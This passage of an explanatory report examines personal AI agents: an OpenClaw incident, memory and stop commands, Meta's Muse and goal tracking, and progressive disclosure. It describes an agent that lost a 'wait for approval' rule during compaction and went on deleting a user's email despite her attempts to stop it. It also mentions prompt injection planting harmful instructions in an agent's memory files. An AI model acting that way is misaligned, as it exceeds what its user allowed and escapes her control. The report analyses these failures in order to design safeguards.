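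The summary might read: "User wants the inbox cleaned up. Reviewed 283 emails. Keep family, bank and payroll. Delete 190 newsletters and old notices." The task and categories are correct, but the suggested deletions now look like a to-do list, and the summary includes no instruction to wait.

After the first compaction, about 247 more emails fit before the next one. Suppose each summary has a 95% chance of keeping the rule. The software builds each summary from the previous one, so once the rule is dropped, later summaries cannot restore it. The chance that the rule survives seven compactions is therefore 0.95⁷, or about 70%.

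| | Test inbox | Real inbox |
|---|---|---|
| Emails | 50 | 2,000 |
| Text to read | 30,000 tokens | 1,200,000 tokens |
| Compactions | 0 | 7 |
| Chance that a rule stated in the chat survives | 100% | About 70% |
| Chance that a rule enforced by software survives | 100% | 100% |

The last row is different because an enforced rule is stored outside the context window. The model can request a deletion, but the program that carries it out first checks a setting and waits for the user's approval. Summarizing the conversation to save space cannot remove that setting. Similarly, if the agent has read-only access to the account, the email service will refuse the deletion regardless of what remains in the context window.

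A rule written in AGENTS.md outlasts compaction because the Gateway adds the workspace files to the model's input again on each turn, but the model can still ignore it. ClawDocs likewise notes that the model usually follows a ban on purchases written into SOUL.md, but that nothing enforces it.

The actions in Yue's screenshot were command-line commands, and OpenClaw has a setting that makes the agent ask before running such commands. With the simplest option, the agent would also have asked before harmless inbox searches, which soon becomes tiresome. Another option lets the owner list commands that the agent may run without asking. According to ClawDocs, OpenClaw shows no approval prompts by default.

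OpenClaw also has softer protections against losing information during compaction. It can have the agent save notes to disk beforehand, and a user who starts compaction manually can say what the summary should focus on. By default, the summary keeps identifiers, such as a message's reference number, exactly. OpenClaw's compaction guide describes no similar guarantee for a user's instructions, though losing an instruction can do far more damage than losing a reference number.

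### Stopping an agent, and undoing what it did

Yue's messages may have failed because of how OpenClaw recognises a command to stop. It compares each message with a list of phrases, and a match ends the run without relying on the model to comply. A release dated 24 February, the day after Yue's post, greatly lengthened the list. According to the release notes (OpenClaw, 2026), it added "please stop", "stop openclaw" and equivalents in several languages, began to accept "do not do that", and allowed punctuation at the end, as in "STOP OPENCLAW!!!". The timing suggests that the developers were responding to the incident.

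The phrase still has to stand alone, so a request such as "stop my newspaper subscription" does not shut down the agent, but "please stop deleting my email" presumably doesn't either. A user whose email is being deleted is unlikely to know which wording works. A stop button avoids this problem if the user can reach it from the device they have with them.

Scheduled work is harder to stop because ending one run doesn't necessarily end the job. OpenClaw's present rules differ according to what the user does:

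| What the user does | Run in progress | Later runs |
|---|---|---|
| Presses Stop | Ends, with no retry | Continue on schedule if the job repeats |
| Shuts down the Gateway | Ends, but may start again after a restart | None until the Gateway is running |
| Deletes the conversation where the job began | May continue | May continue |
| Disables the job | Ends | None until someone enables it again |

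Yue stopped a task she had given in conversation by ending the processes on the host. But under the rules of late 2026, a scheduled job stopped this way could run again when the Gateway restarted, because the software would treat the shutdown as accidental. When a user deletes a conversation, OpenClaw warns that its jobs may keep running, and it shows this warning even to users who have turned deletion warnings off.

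Stopping the agent does not undo what it has already done. The command in Yue's screenshot moved messages to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for 30 days, so she could probably have restored much of what she lost. Under OpenClaw's default rules, the agent should prefer the trash to permanent deletion for this reason. OpenClaw also recommends keeping the workspace in git, a program that stores earlier versions of files. An owner can then undo a bad change to the agent's memory, but cannot use git to restore a deleted email or recall a sent one.

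### Remembering is one ability among several

Better memory would have solved only part of the problem in Yue's case. Ding and colleagues argue that researchers should study everything an agent carries forward, including permissions, unfinished tasks and records of past actions. For each item, they consider what authorises it to influence an action, where it applies, whether it can change, where it came from, whether anyone can reverse its effects, and whether it counts as evidence, a preference or a command.

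Their approach separates four abilities that people might expect to come together. The agent had to remember the order to wait, and apparently it did not. Permission was a separate problem, because the agent had technical access to delete mail and only the order to wait prevented it from doing so. When the order was lost, the access remained. A safer design blocks deletion unless a current permission is on record.

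The agent may also have retained the instructions to be proactive after Yue removed them, since text that an agent has read can survive in a summary or memory note. Ding and colleagues warn that deleted records can persist in such derived material. ChatGPT users face a similar problem.

If an agent has acted on a mistaken note for a month, its owner needs more than an undo button. The owner has to find and correct the note to prevent further mistakes, then trace the actions that depended on it and reverse those that can still be reversed.

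Benchmarks mostly test the first of these abilities. A typical one gives a model a long history and asks questions about it. Others test whether a model uses a memory when choosing an action or adjusts when a fact changes. Ding and colleagues coded 435 works and found more attention to accumulating and retrieving information than to controlling, recovering or giving it up. They describe the collection as a map of the field, not a full count, so it supports a judgment about emphasis but not a precise percentage.

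There are exceptions, such as Jarin and colleagues' audit of what five assistants revealed after deletion. Ding and colleagues propose a broader test, the Always-On Evaluation Protocol, which presents a system with a series of events and takes snapshots of its stored state. The score depends on both how well the system answered and whether it made the required changes and repairs. Such a test could catch an agent that correctly reports that a permission was withdrawn but acts on it anyway. The protocol is still a pilot. Among other things, it has shown which necessary records current memory software does not expose.

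### Files that the owner can read

OpenClaw's files solve a problem that Jarin and colleagues found in ChatGPT, where the memory page showed much less than the assistant could reveal. An OpenClaw owner can open MEMORY.md in any text editor, see the exact words the model will receive and correct an outdated note about their diet. The files also belong to the owner, who can move them to another computer or switch to another company's model without starting again. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a description of the system by the research group Bau Lab, calls the design "intentionally simple", with files that the agent can extend as easily as a person can.

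The agent's ability to edit its own instructions is also a weakness. It may gradually change them, and a hostile message might trick it into saving a harmful one (prompt injection). The owner has to notice these changes. Most owners would not know that the files contained instructions to be proactive. Yue knew to search for them and still could not be sure she had found them all.

Besides the readable files, the agent keeps transcripts, schedules and login details in databases elsewhere on the machine. The developers moved the heartbeat's checklist there too when they retired HEARTBEAT.md, so owners who could once open it in a text editor now need OpenClaw's own tools. Local storage does not make the contents private, because the Gateway sends memory text to whichever company runs the model. By default, it also sends passages to OpenAI to make them searchable.

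OpenClaw therefore suits people such as the Bengaluru consultant whom MK interviewed. He works in IT and also uses his agent to switch on his PC and vacuum particular rooms of his home. But in January 2026 a maintainer known as Shadow warned that for anybody who cannot use a command line, OpenClaw is "far too dangerous of a project for you to use safely".

Version 2.0, released in August 2026, made installation faster and redesigned the interface, so more people without that skill can now get an agent running. But by default, the agent's tools still run directly on the owner's computer, without a sandbox. Approval prompts are also off by default, though an owner who knows this can turn them on with a single command.

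## Meta's Muse: turning a stated goal into a tracked plan

Muse offers much of what OpenClaw does, including memory and scheduled jobs, to people who don't use the command line. Users don't need to set up anything at home, because Meta gives each of them a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own browser that runs in Meta's data centres. In *What Meta Got Right With Muse*, product designer Polat (2026) argues that every core component had existed in other products for over a year and that Meta succeeded by combining them well. Polat describes one main chat with separate spaces for ideas, goals and the documents Muse creates.

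A goal is harder for an agent to handle than a scheduled task such as summarising the morning's email, because a goal like getting fit names only the result. Somebody still has to choose the steps, check whether they are working and change them if they aren't. In marketing quoted by The National (2026), Meta promises that Muse "tracks your progress and proactively takes tasks off your plate". Tracking helps people do a task themselves, whereas taking it off their plate means doing it for them. Nearly all the research behind this pattern concerns tracking.

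### From a wish to a plan

Users can tell Muse a goal in the chat, but Meta doesn't expect everyone to have one ready. *Muse's mission* (Reece, 2026) quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer: "Most people never say what they want." Wang's examples include eating healthier food, opening a bakery and spending more time with family. None of these has a deadline or a way to measure progress, so an agent has to ask questions before it can make a plan.

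Muse also makes its own suggestions in an Ideas tab. In *Meta's Amusing Muse*, Siegler (2026) found that Meta kept updating the tab, apparently using the user's chats and connected services. A goal in Muse can therefore start from something the user said or something the software inferred.

According to Meta, Muse responds to a stated goal by working out a plan with the user, including the time and other resources it will take. After that, Muse "advances the work on its own" and checks in if circumstances change or a step needs approval, such as sending an email. iClarified's *Meta Launches Muse, a Personal AI Agent That Handles Everyday Tasks* (2026) describes a Goals tab that shows long-running projects with their plan and progress, and interactive dashboards that Muse can build. A user who reads the audit trail can catch a badly chosen step before Muse takes it.

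*First Impression of Muse*, from the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives, gives a small example of tracking in its account of the first day with the product. The writer had Muse sort all incoming email at five each morning, pick out the messages that most needed a reply, and send a reminder if the writer had not replied by six in the evening. This setup has the main parts of a goal tracker: a target, a time to check, evidence of progress (the sent mail) and a response to a missed step.

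In the tests so far, most revisions have come from users. In *I tried Meta Muse for a week*, Radochia (2026) asked Muse to search eBay twice a day for vintage electronics. The first results were in poor condition or didn't match, so Radochia told Muse to include only items in excellent condition or new in box, sort by newest and skip listings without a fixed price. After that, the search worked "perfectly" and replaced about half an hour of browsing each night. Radochia could not have given all those conditions at the start, because some became obvious only after the first results.

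Meta makes the more ambitious promise that Muse will adjust a training plan "as the rest of someone's life shifts". A one-day test and a one-week test are too short to show whether it does this well, but they do show how a sensible plan can stall on an ordinary step. When MBI Deep Dives asked Muse to order dinner, the login process looped three times before the writer gave up. Muse also suggested a jacket at a discount that had already ended.

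### One goal over eight weeks

This example is invented but uses only functions that Meta or the reviewers describe. Ruth wants to talk to her partner's parents in Spanish when they visit in eight weeks. The agent asks how much Spanish she knows, how much time she has and what she wants to talk about. She answers that she studied Spanish for two years at school, can spare a couple of hours a week and mainly hopes to hold a conversation over dinner without an interpreter.

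The agent proposes a 45-minute online lesson every Tuesday and three 20-minute practice sessions a week. That comes to 105 minutes a week, or 840 before the visit. The agent can find the tutor and manage the calendar, but Ruth has to practise herself.

| Week | What the agent does | What Ruth does | Minutes so far, against the original plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compares tutors, books one after Ruth approves the price, fills in her calendar | One lesson, three practice sessions | 105 of 105 |
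| 2 | Prepares a list of words about food and family | One lesson, three practice sessions | 210 of 210 |
| 3 | Finds the tutor's email about a missed lesson and asks Ruth what happened | One practice session | 230 of 315 |
| 4 | Moves the lesson to Saturday and adds a fourth practice session | One lesson, four practice sessions | 355 of 420 |
| 5 to 8 | Keeps the new schedule, then asks how the dinner went | One lesson and four practice sessions each week | 855 of 840 |

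After the third week, Ruth is 85 minutes behind. One extra session a week would recover 100 minutes over the remaining five weeks, but the right revision depends on why she missed the lesson. If she always works late on Tuesdays, moving the lesson solves the problem. If she has found the lessons dull, extra practice will make things worse. If she spent the week speaking Spanish with her partner at breakfast, the record is wrong and she isn't behind. The agent can't determine the reason from her email and calendar, so it has to ask her.

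It could also mislead Ruth by cutting the target from 840 minutes to 750, which would put her back on track without any extra practice. That might be the right decision, but Ruth should make it, and she can do so only if the Goals tab keeps the original target next to the new one.

Some evidence suggests that the days after a lapse are a good time to step in. Milkman and colleagues (2021), in *Megastudies Improve the Impact of Applied Behavioural Science*, tested 54 four-week programmes on 61,293 members of an American gym chain. The most successful programme raised weekly visits by 27% by giving members a tiny bonus for coming back after a missed workout. But only 8% of the programmes had a measurable effect after the four weeks ended. An agent can keep sending reminders for longer, but the study doesn't show whether people would keep responding to them.

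### Why keeping track helps

Psychologists often describe pursuing a goal as a feedback loop, a view that Charles Carver and Michael Scheier set out in 1982. A person compares their present state with the one they want, notices a gap and acts to reduce it, much as a thermostat turns on the heating. People often avoid this comparison, particularly when they suspect bad news, and without it nothing prompts them to act. Thomas Webb, Betty Chang and Yael Benn named this avoidance "the ostrich problem" in 2013. Software that makes the comparison on schedule could help someone who would rather not look at their bank balance.

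*Does Monitoring Goal Progress Promote Goal Attainment?* (Harkin et al., 2016) combined the results of 138 experiments, which had 19,951 participants in total. Each experiment compared people encouraged to monitor their progress with people who were not. Most of the goals were about health, such as losing weight or quitting smoking. The encouragement had a very large effect on how often people monitored themselves (d = 1.98) and a smaller effect on whether they reached their goals (d = 0.40).

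The effect size d is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. If results in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, the chance that a randomly chosen monitored person does better than a randomly chosen unmonitored one is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For d = 0.40, this is about 61%, compared with 50% if monitoring made no difference. The effect is useful, but the unmonitored person still does better in about four pairs out of ten.

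Monitoring progress worked better when people physically recorded it and when they reported it to others or made it public. An agent with a Goals tab keeps that record. It is less clear whether telling software counts as telling others, though one of the coaching trials below offers a hint.

An if-then plan, which psychologists call an implementation intention, links a specific situation to a specific action. For Ruth it could be "If I have just cleared the dinner table, then I will practise for 20 minutes". Deciding in advance should make the moment easier to notice and the action more automatic. *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) combined 94 tests with more than 8,000 participants and found an effect of d = 0.65. By the same conversion, a person with such a plan does better than one without it about 68% of the time. A much larger 2024 review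 by Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer covered 642 tests and found effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the outcome, so the 2006 figure is near the top of the range.

A plan written by an agent may not have this form. "Practise three times a week", for example, doesn't specify a situation. The agent could send a reminder at half past seven, but that may not have the same effect. In *Beyond Self-Tracking and Reminders*, Stawarz, Cox and Blandford (2015) followed 133 people who tried to form a habit over four weeks. Reminders helped them repeat the action but hindered it from becoming automatic, whereas linking it to an event in their day made it more automatic. Someone who practises only when reminded may stop when they change agents. For a goal that should outlast the agent, it would be better to help the user choose a cue and then send fewer reminders.

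### Trials of AI coaches

These meta-analyses mostly cover diaries, step counters and written plans. Trials of AI coaches are more relevant to Muse. In the largest health trial among them, *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program*, Mathioudakis and colleagues (2025) randomly referred 368 overweight adults with prediabetes to either an app or a remote programme led by human coaches. The app came with a connected scale and sent notifications adapted to each person's records. After 12 months, 31.7% of the app group and 31.9% of the human-led group had met a combined standard for weight, exercise and blood sugar.

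Dropout was high in both groups but lower with the app. Of the people referred to the app, 93.4% started and 63.9% finished, compared with 82.7% and 50.3% of those referred to the human-led programmes. The trial is good evidence that software can match this kind of human coaching. It had no group without coaching, so it can't show how many people would have reached the standard anyway.

Conversational coaching may add less than designers hope. In *Bloom*, Jörke and colleagues (2025) gave 54 people an exercise app for four weeks, half with a coach built on a large language model and half without. Both groups became more active, with no significant difference between them, though those with the coach enjoyed exercise more and believed more strongly in its benefits. A trial this small could easily miss an effect of d = 0.40, so the result doesn't show that the coach was useless. It does suggest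 that much of the benefit comes from planning and tracking, which need no language model.

*AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné, 2026) reports an experiment with 517 people, enough to look for smaller effects. Participants were assigned to discuss a career goal with a chatbot, answer a written questionnaire on similar topics, or get no support. Two weeks later, the chatbot group reported more progress than the group without support (d = 0.33, meaning that a randomly chosen chatbot user would report more progress than a randomly chosen person without support about 59% of the time). The chatbot group did not report significantly more progress overall than the questionnaire group, but they felt more accountable, and people who felt more accountable tended to report more progress. People may therefore respond to a chatbot somewhat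 as they do to a person who will ask how things went. The study was too short to show whether this continues once the novelty wears off.

An older study, *Comparing Artificial Intelligence and Human Coaching Goal Attainment Efficacy* (Terblanche et al., 2022), compares two randomised trials over ten months, one with human coaches and one with a fairly simple chatbot. In both trials, the coached participants made more progress than the control group, and by the end the chatbot's effect was about as large as the human coaches'. But participants weren't randomly assigned to a human or a chatbot, so differences between the trials could have hidden a difference in effectiveness between the two kinds of coaching.

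In all four trials, the participants pursued the goals themselves by walking, changing what they ate or working on their careers, while the software advised and reminded them. None of the trials tested an agent pursuing goals on a person's behalf, which is the part of Muse that Meta promotes most. The d = 0.40 result for people who monitor their own progress cannot be applied to an agent tracking its own work.

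The evidence for goals that Muse pursues by itself is anecdotal. Wang promoted a challenge to save $1,000 with Muse's help, and people reported finding cheaper insurance, forgotten subscriptions and unused gift cards. TechRadar's *Meta's chief AI officer says its Muse AI can save you $1,000* notes that many of the early examples came from Meta employees. TechRadar's own tester saved $35. That tester may have had few savings to find, but people who save little are also less likely to post about it, so the public successes are a poor guide to what most users can expect. A proper trial would give two groups the same chore, let only one delegate it, and compare their results and the time they spent, including time checking the agent.

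### Who does the logging

A goal assistant can become another chore if the user has to supply the tracking data, as in the field study that AI Engineer cites. Muse partly avoids this by connecting to other services, which Siegler says include Apple's calendar, reminders and health data, Gmail, and Google Calendar. Radochia never had to log replies to product offers, because Muse could check the inbox to see whether Radochia had responded and what came back.

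Automatic logging covers only what leaves a digital trace. Muse could confirm Ruth's lessons from her tutor's emails, but it would miss the Spanish she spoke at breakfast unless she reported it. Automatic logging might also make recording too easy, because users no longer have to pay attention to their own progress, as people did in the experiments that Harkin and colleagues combined. If nobody opens the dashboard, the agent has a record but the user gets no feedback. The reminder at six in the evening works better because it reaches the user while they can still answer the email. It needs only one fact from the record and takes a few seconds of the user's time.

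### When the number replaces the aim

Ruth wants to talk to two people at dinner, but the agent measures her progress in minutes of practice. She could reach 855 minutes by repeating easy flashcards and still be lost when her partner's father tells a story. This is a general problem, because software tracks what it can measure and people then work towards that measure. An agent that acts on the user's behalf can make it worse. If the goal is to save $1,000, cancelling a gym membership counts as progress, even if the user also wants to get fit.

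Measuring an activity can also make it less enjoyable. *The Hidden Cost of Personal Quantification* (Etkin, 2016) reports six experiments in which people who measured an activity, such as walking or colouring, tended to do more of it but enjoyed it less. The loss of enjoyment made them less likely to continue when they were free to stop. This matters little for paying off a debt, but a weekly total could reduce people's enjoyment of a hobby or of time with their family, which is on Wang's list of wishes.

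The evidence on monitoring supports using a rough measure rather than none. But Harkin and colleagues also found that monitoring mainly improves whatever people monitor, so tracking a behaviour changes the behaviour more reliably than the result it is meant to produce. A plan can allow for this by checking the result directly from time to time. In Ruth's case, the tutor could hold ten minutes of unprepared dinner conversation in Spanish every other week. If her practice minutes rise but her conversation doesn't improve, the agent should propose a different kind of practice.

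### Whose goal it is

A goal that Muse infers may not be one the user has chosen, even if the inference is accurate. For example, Muse might read a few messages about a tight pair of trousers and suggest a weight-loss plan. Sheldon and Elliot (1999), in *Goal Striving, Need Satisfaction, and Longitudinal Well-Being*, found that people put more sustained effort into goals that fit their interests and values, and gained more well-being from reaching them. Accepting a suggested goal with one tap doesn't show that it fits the user's interests and values. Meta's interests may also influence which goals Muse suggests, because Meta plans to take a small fee from transactions and would earn more from a goal that requires shopping than from one that doesn't.

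Wang's statement contains a fair reply. If people rarely express what they want, an assistant that only waits for instructions will mostly help those who already know. People also get ideas from friends and advertisements, and a goal isn't worthless because a friend suggested it. But the user needs to be able to recognise a suggestion and turn it down. Keeping ideas and goals in separate tabs helps, provided nothing moves from one to the other unless the user decides it should. The agent could also store where each goal came from, so that the user can tell a goal they stated in March from one the agent guessed from four emails. It would then be easier to drop a guess that had become a project without the user noticing.

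### When doing it was the point

In August 2026, a month before Muse's launch, Sherry Turkle, an MIT professor who studies people's relationships with technology, criticised Mark Zuckerberg's vision of AI assistants involved in health, home life and careers. She told Fortune (2026) that it would "delegate things that other people savor". Meta says that an agent that does more of the work frees people to "focus on what matters to them". Both can be right about different steps of the same goal. Ruth loses nothing when the agent compares tutors' prices, but she learns less Spanish if it also writes her messages to her partner's parents, even though the messages are better.

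*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) measured this loss in a classroom experiment with nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey, who practised mathematics with or without a chatbot. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than those without one, but scored 17% lower in a later exam taken without it. A version that gave teacher-prepared hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127% and largely removed the harm in the exam. The students were not using a personal agent, and an exam differs from an everyday task such as a dinner. Still, the experiment shows that help can improve people's work without teaching them to do it, and that the design of the help can determine whether they learn.

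Muse's approval rules don't make this distinction. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* reports that Muse must ask before more sensitive actions but can go ahead with lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised. Translating a word list or drafting a practice paragraph carries almost no risk, so an agent would have good reason to do either without asking, but Ruth most needs to do these steps herself. The plan would have to mark them as hers from the start. The agent could ask her about this when it first divides the goal into steps, and again in week three, when she is behind and most tempted to let it do her homework.

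## From a 1984 word processor to a single chat: showing beginners less at first

Muse keeps its suggestions, plans and files behind a single chat, so a new user can start without learning about any of them. This is called progressive disclosure. In its best-known test, in 1984, John Carroll and Caroline Carrithers of IBM's Watson Research Center taught beginners to use a word processor with its advanced functions blocked.

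### The training-wheels experiment

A beginner who only wanted to type a letter faced menus full of other functions, and one wrong choice could take them to a part of the program they didn't know how to exit. Carroll and Carrithers took a commercial word processor and disabled the functions that new users rarely needed and often got lost in. The menus still listed those functions, but choosing one only produced a message that it was not available.

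One group learned to type a letter on this "training wheels" version, and a control group learned on the full system. The usability specialist Jakob Nielsen reports in *Progressive Disclosure* (July 2026) that the training-wheels group learned the task faster and scored better on a comprehension test afterwards. The control group spent almost a quarter of its time recovering from errors that the training-wheels version made impossible.

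The comprehension scores suggest that people don't learn less about a system when it prevents them from making mistakes. Carroll and Carrithers, in *Blocking learner error states in a training-wheels system*, report that the reduced word processor made learning more efficient both for people who learned by doing and for people who learned from a book.

Most people eventually need some of the blocked functions. Catrambone and Carroll (1987), in *Learning a word processing system with training wheels and guided exploration*, combined the reduced system with looser teaching, in which learners try things out with brief hints. The original design should help people move to the full system because they learned on the real program, so the basic commands worked the same way afterwards and the blocked ones were already in their places in the menus. But typing letters gives no practice with the advanced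 functions, and removing the block brings back the errors it prevented.

### Choosing what to show first

Training wheels are temporary, but most products need an arrangement that can stay. In 2006 Nielsen recommended progressive disclosure to give people both power and simplicity. *progressive disclosure*, a set of notes on the pattern, gives two conditions for it to work. The first screen must contain everything people often need and nothing that confuses them, and the way from there to the rest must be obvious.

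In the 2026 article, Nielsen bases the split on how often people use each function, as measured by usage data, field studies and support logs. A button's label should describe what it opens, such as "Advanced color settings", because people can't tell from "More…" what they will find. Nielsen recommends stopping at two levels and estimates, without having measured it, that every further level halves the chance of finding a function. By that estimate, people would be an eighth as likely to find a function on the fourth level as on the first.

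However, Nielsen wants prices, requirements, risks and privacy terms on the first level even if people seldom look at them. This would keep facts such as the dentist's cancellation fee in view.

One argument for short menus comes from Hick's law, under which the time people take to choose among *n* equally likely options grows with log₂(*n* + 1). This is 2 bits of information with three options and about 5 with 30, so the shorter list cuts the work of deciding by about 60%. Nielsen points out that a whole task won't speed up by that much, because people also have to carry it out. The law also fits practised users better than beginners, who have to read an unfamiliar list before they can choose from it.

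Nielsen differs from the 1984 experiment on who the second level is for. Most people learn enough to do their work and then stop, so Nielsen divides tasks by how common they are rather than dividing people into beginners and experts. The same person uses the first screen most days and occasionally opens an advanced setting. This is sensible, but it makes the 1984 result weaker evidence for today's products. Carroll and Carrithers made certain errors impossible, while a new user of a phone app can open its advanced settings in the first minute and get just as lost as if they had never been hidden.

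Showing too little also causes trouble. In *From Parking Meters to Vending Machines*, Henderson, Grace and colleagues (2023) found that self-service machines with few or no instructions left people unsure how to start. Machines that gave all their instructions at once tended to overwhelm people, who didn't know where to start.

### Functions, activity and independence

A word processor mainly has functions to reveal. Designers of a personal agent can also decide how gradually to reveal what it has done and why, and they can let it do more without asking as the user gains experience.

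Deciding which functions to show beginners is separate from deciding how much to tell them about what the agent has done. Somebody might know everything an agent can do and have no idea what it did last night. Overlooking something the agent did can also be worse than overlooking a convenient function, because it may have been a mistake made in the user's name. So evidence that beginners learn better from a short menu doesn't show that they are better off with a short account of the agent's work.

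### Explaining a mood score bit by bit

Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, tested how much of its working an intelligent system should show. Their program, the E-meter, rated how positive a piece of writing was on a gauge from 0 to 100. The underlying model was a linear regression, simple enough to explain in full:

score = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₆₀₀*x*₆₀₀

Each *x* stands for the appearance of one of 600 words, each *w* is that word's positive or negative weight, and *b* is a starting value. The E-meter ignored all other words. It was off by about 16 points on average. One version showed only the gauge, while the other also coloured the words as people typed, green for positive and orange or red for negative.

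Before trying either version, 74 people recruited online watched animations of both. They expected the coloured version to be more accurate, although the average ratings were close (4.24 and 4.57). Each person then used one version while writing at least 100 words about an emotional experience, did the same with the other, and chose which they would use again. They split 37 to 37 and trusted the two versions about equally.

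Participants' comments show that they weren't indifferent. Many who chose the colours liked seeing how the rating came about. Thirteen people found the colours distracting, though a standard questionnaire showed no difference in mental workload between the versions. The colours also exposed mistakes. One participant had expressed their most negative thought with the word "isolated", which the E-meter marked as unimportant, and this kept bothering them.

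About a quarter of the people who chose the plain gauge said they preferred it because it took the whole text into account. It didn't, because both versions added up the same word weights. Some people who saw less of the system therefore credited it with an ability it lacked. This is the most worrying result for personal agents, because someone who overestimates an agent has less reason to check its work.

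Springer and Whittaker then interviewed 12 students as they used the program. Half saw the colours while typing. The others saw only the gauge until they had finished and pressed a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" Four of the 12 thought the colours contradicted the gauge, because they assumed that mostly green words should produce a positive score. If, for example, four cheerful words add 3 points each and "angry" takes away 20, the text looks mostly green but its score falls by 8. One student eventually worked out that certain words must count for more.

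Another student pressed the button, saw the colours and asked to press it again, hoping for "bullet points to tell me why it works the way it does". That request led Springer and Whittaker to propose an explanation in stages. The first press would give one sentence about the method, the second would show the few most influential words, and later presses would show the other words and how the researchers collected the data. They didn't test this sequence. The experiment also had low stakes, since a wrong mood score had no consequences for the participants.

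A newer experiment, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026), did compare presenting explanations in stages with presenting them all at once. Its 32 participants read about the data behind an AI system, in explanations that were either summaries or detailed accounts. Detailed accounts increased people's trust, their sense that the system was fair and their feeling of understanding it. People preferred the detail even though it took more mental effort. Presenting it in stages did not effectively reduce that effort, but it made people feel they had learned more.

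That fits poorly with the usual argument that gradual disclosure saves effort. Springer and Whittaker had also found no measurable difference in workload between more and less detail. However, study participants have agreed to read what they are shown, unlike a parent checking an agent between meetings. Neither experiment involved an agent doing errands. An explanation of training data also has a fixed length, while an agent's activity log keeps growing when its user is away.

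### Six choices or one chat

Polat's early October 2026 comparison of ChatGPT and Muse shows two very different first levels. Polat collected six sets of choices from ChatGPT's screens. Some involve Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and one sets the reasoning effort, or how much work the model does before answering.

| Choice | In ChatGPT | In Muse |
|---|---|---|
| Product | ChatGPT or Codex | One app |
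| Where the work runs | This computer, the cloud or a remote machine | A virtual machine at Meta |
| Kind of task | Chat or Work | No such switch |
| Project | Pick one from a list | One main chat, with goals in their own space |
| Conversation | Quick chat or new chat | One main chat |
| Model | Set the reasoning effort | No model selector |

The four choices other than projects and reasoning effort allow 24 combinations, if all of them are compatible. An experienced user skips most of these decisions without thinking, but a beginner who wants to cancel a subscription can't tell which ones matter or whether a wrong choice will make the task fail.

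ChatGPT's Work mode gives each user a cloud computer with the same 8 GB as Muse's, but according to Reece, "no one knows about that". Reece thinks "Work" is a poor name for a mode that people would also use for private errands. This is an impression, not a survey finding, but the problem Reece describes is a failure of Nielsen's second condition, since somebody planning a holiday has no reason to look behind a button marked "Work".

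Muse's chat looks like a text thread. The terms "cron jobs" (scheduled tasks) and "MCP" (a standard for connecting models to tools) don't appear on its screens. When Radochia first opened the app, a mascot gave a tour of the functions. Users can replace the mascot with their own avatar, and Radochia's orange cat types on a laptop while Muse is busy. According to ClawBeat's *How I AI* (2026), a summary of another reviewer's test, the avatar holds an orb when Muse is making media. Users can therefore see roughly what kind of work is under way without opening a log.

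The next level down has a feed of items that may interest the user, next to the Ideas and Goals tabs. MBI Deep Dives describes a "discuss" button in the feed that starts a chat about a particular item. Polat considers the feed redundant. ClawBeat reports that Muse also asks for access to an account only when a task needs it, so people don't face a page of permissions before they know what those are for.

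Muse's system files are a layer further down. eesel AI's *What is Meta Muse?* quotes a commenter on the forum Hacker News who dislikes Meta but found Muse "impressively transparent". The commenter could open these files in the app, including one called AGENTS.md, the name OpenClaw uses for the file that holds its working rules.

Muse has removed some choices altogether instead of disclosing them later. For example, no tab offers a way to run Muse at home. A single chat also has no natural place for the separation that ChatGPT's project-only memory provides. Someone who asks about divorce lawyers on Monday and a colleague's birthday on Tuesday may want those topics kept separate, even if that adds a button.

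Polat calls ChatGPT clunky by comparison, and Radochia felt at ease with Muse immediately. But a designer and a technology reviewer are unrepresentative of people who have never used an agent. Meta promises "no learning curve", but its announcement includes no measurements of how well beginners do. Muse topped the free chart in Apple's US App Store, though Polat attributes this partly to heavy advertising and generous free use. Radochia's regular jobs used only about 6% of the weekly free allowance per day. To measure the single chat's effect, somebody would have to give beginners the same agent at the same price with two different interfaces.

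### Finding out what the agent can do

An empty chat box is simple, but it hides nearly everything the agent can do. People can recognise a function they want in a menu, while in a chat they have to think of it first. Nielsen calls the result a "disclosure cliff". For example, Meta advertises that Muse can negotiate for its users, but a beginner who has never heard of software doing that won't ask it to haggle over a phone bill.

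The most common remedy is to suggest requests to users. *Durable patterns in AI product design*, a summary of the designer Luke Wroblewski's views, reports that suggested questions drive "a huge percentage of all interactions" in products he has built, but it gives no figure. Even a very high figure would show only that people click on suggestions, perhaps just because the buttons are there. Better evidence that suggestions help would be users later making requests that nobody had suggested to them.

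Muse's Ideas tab does this with personalised suggestions, and Siegler praises its simplicity. People learn more from a relevant suggestion than from a generic one, since someone with three unanswered school emails can see at once why an agent might help. But the company then chooses which abilities people hear about, and it has the same commercial interest in that choice as when it suggests goals. OpenAI's dots take the approach further by starting conversations themselves.

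Wroblewski also recommends teaching by demonstration, as when a program draws charts as soon as someone uploads a spreadsheet. Muse gave MBI Deep Dives a similar demonstration by accident. It didn't finish one request straight away, but worked on it overnight and had the results ready when the writer opened the app in the morning. One experience like that teaches a user that the agent keeps working after they close the app.

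One advantage of a chat over a menu is that people can ask it what it can do with their calendar and then ask a follow-up question. But the model generates the answer, and models can be wrong about their own tools. People also have to suspect that a calendar function exists before they think to ask about it.

Better suggestions can't help everyone. In *Muse Is What Meta Means by ‘Personal Superintelligence’*, Heer (2026) looked for uses for Muse by watching two demonstration videos and reading reviews. Most of the demonstrations involved buying something. Heer's own tasks included watering plants, cleaning rooms, buying groceries and repairing things, and Muse could do very little of this. Heer understood the product well enough and still had little use for it, so not every unused function is a failure of disclosure.

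### Finding out what the agent did

Agents generate more activity than anyone wants to read. Nielsen says an agent that reports all 60 of its tool calls is like a settings screen with 60 switches. The first level should show the outcome and any decision about spending money, contacting someone or deleting files, with the full log one click away. Wroblewski's version shrinks each tool call to a single line that people can expand.

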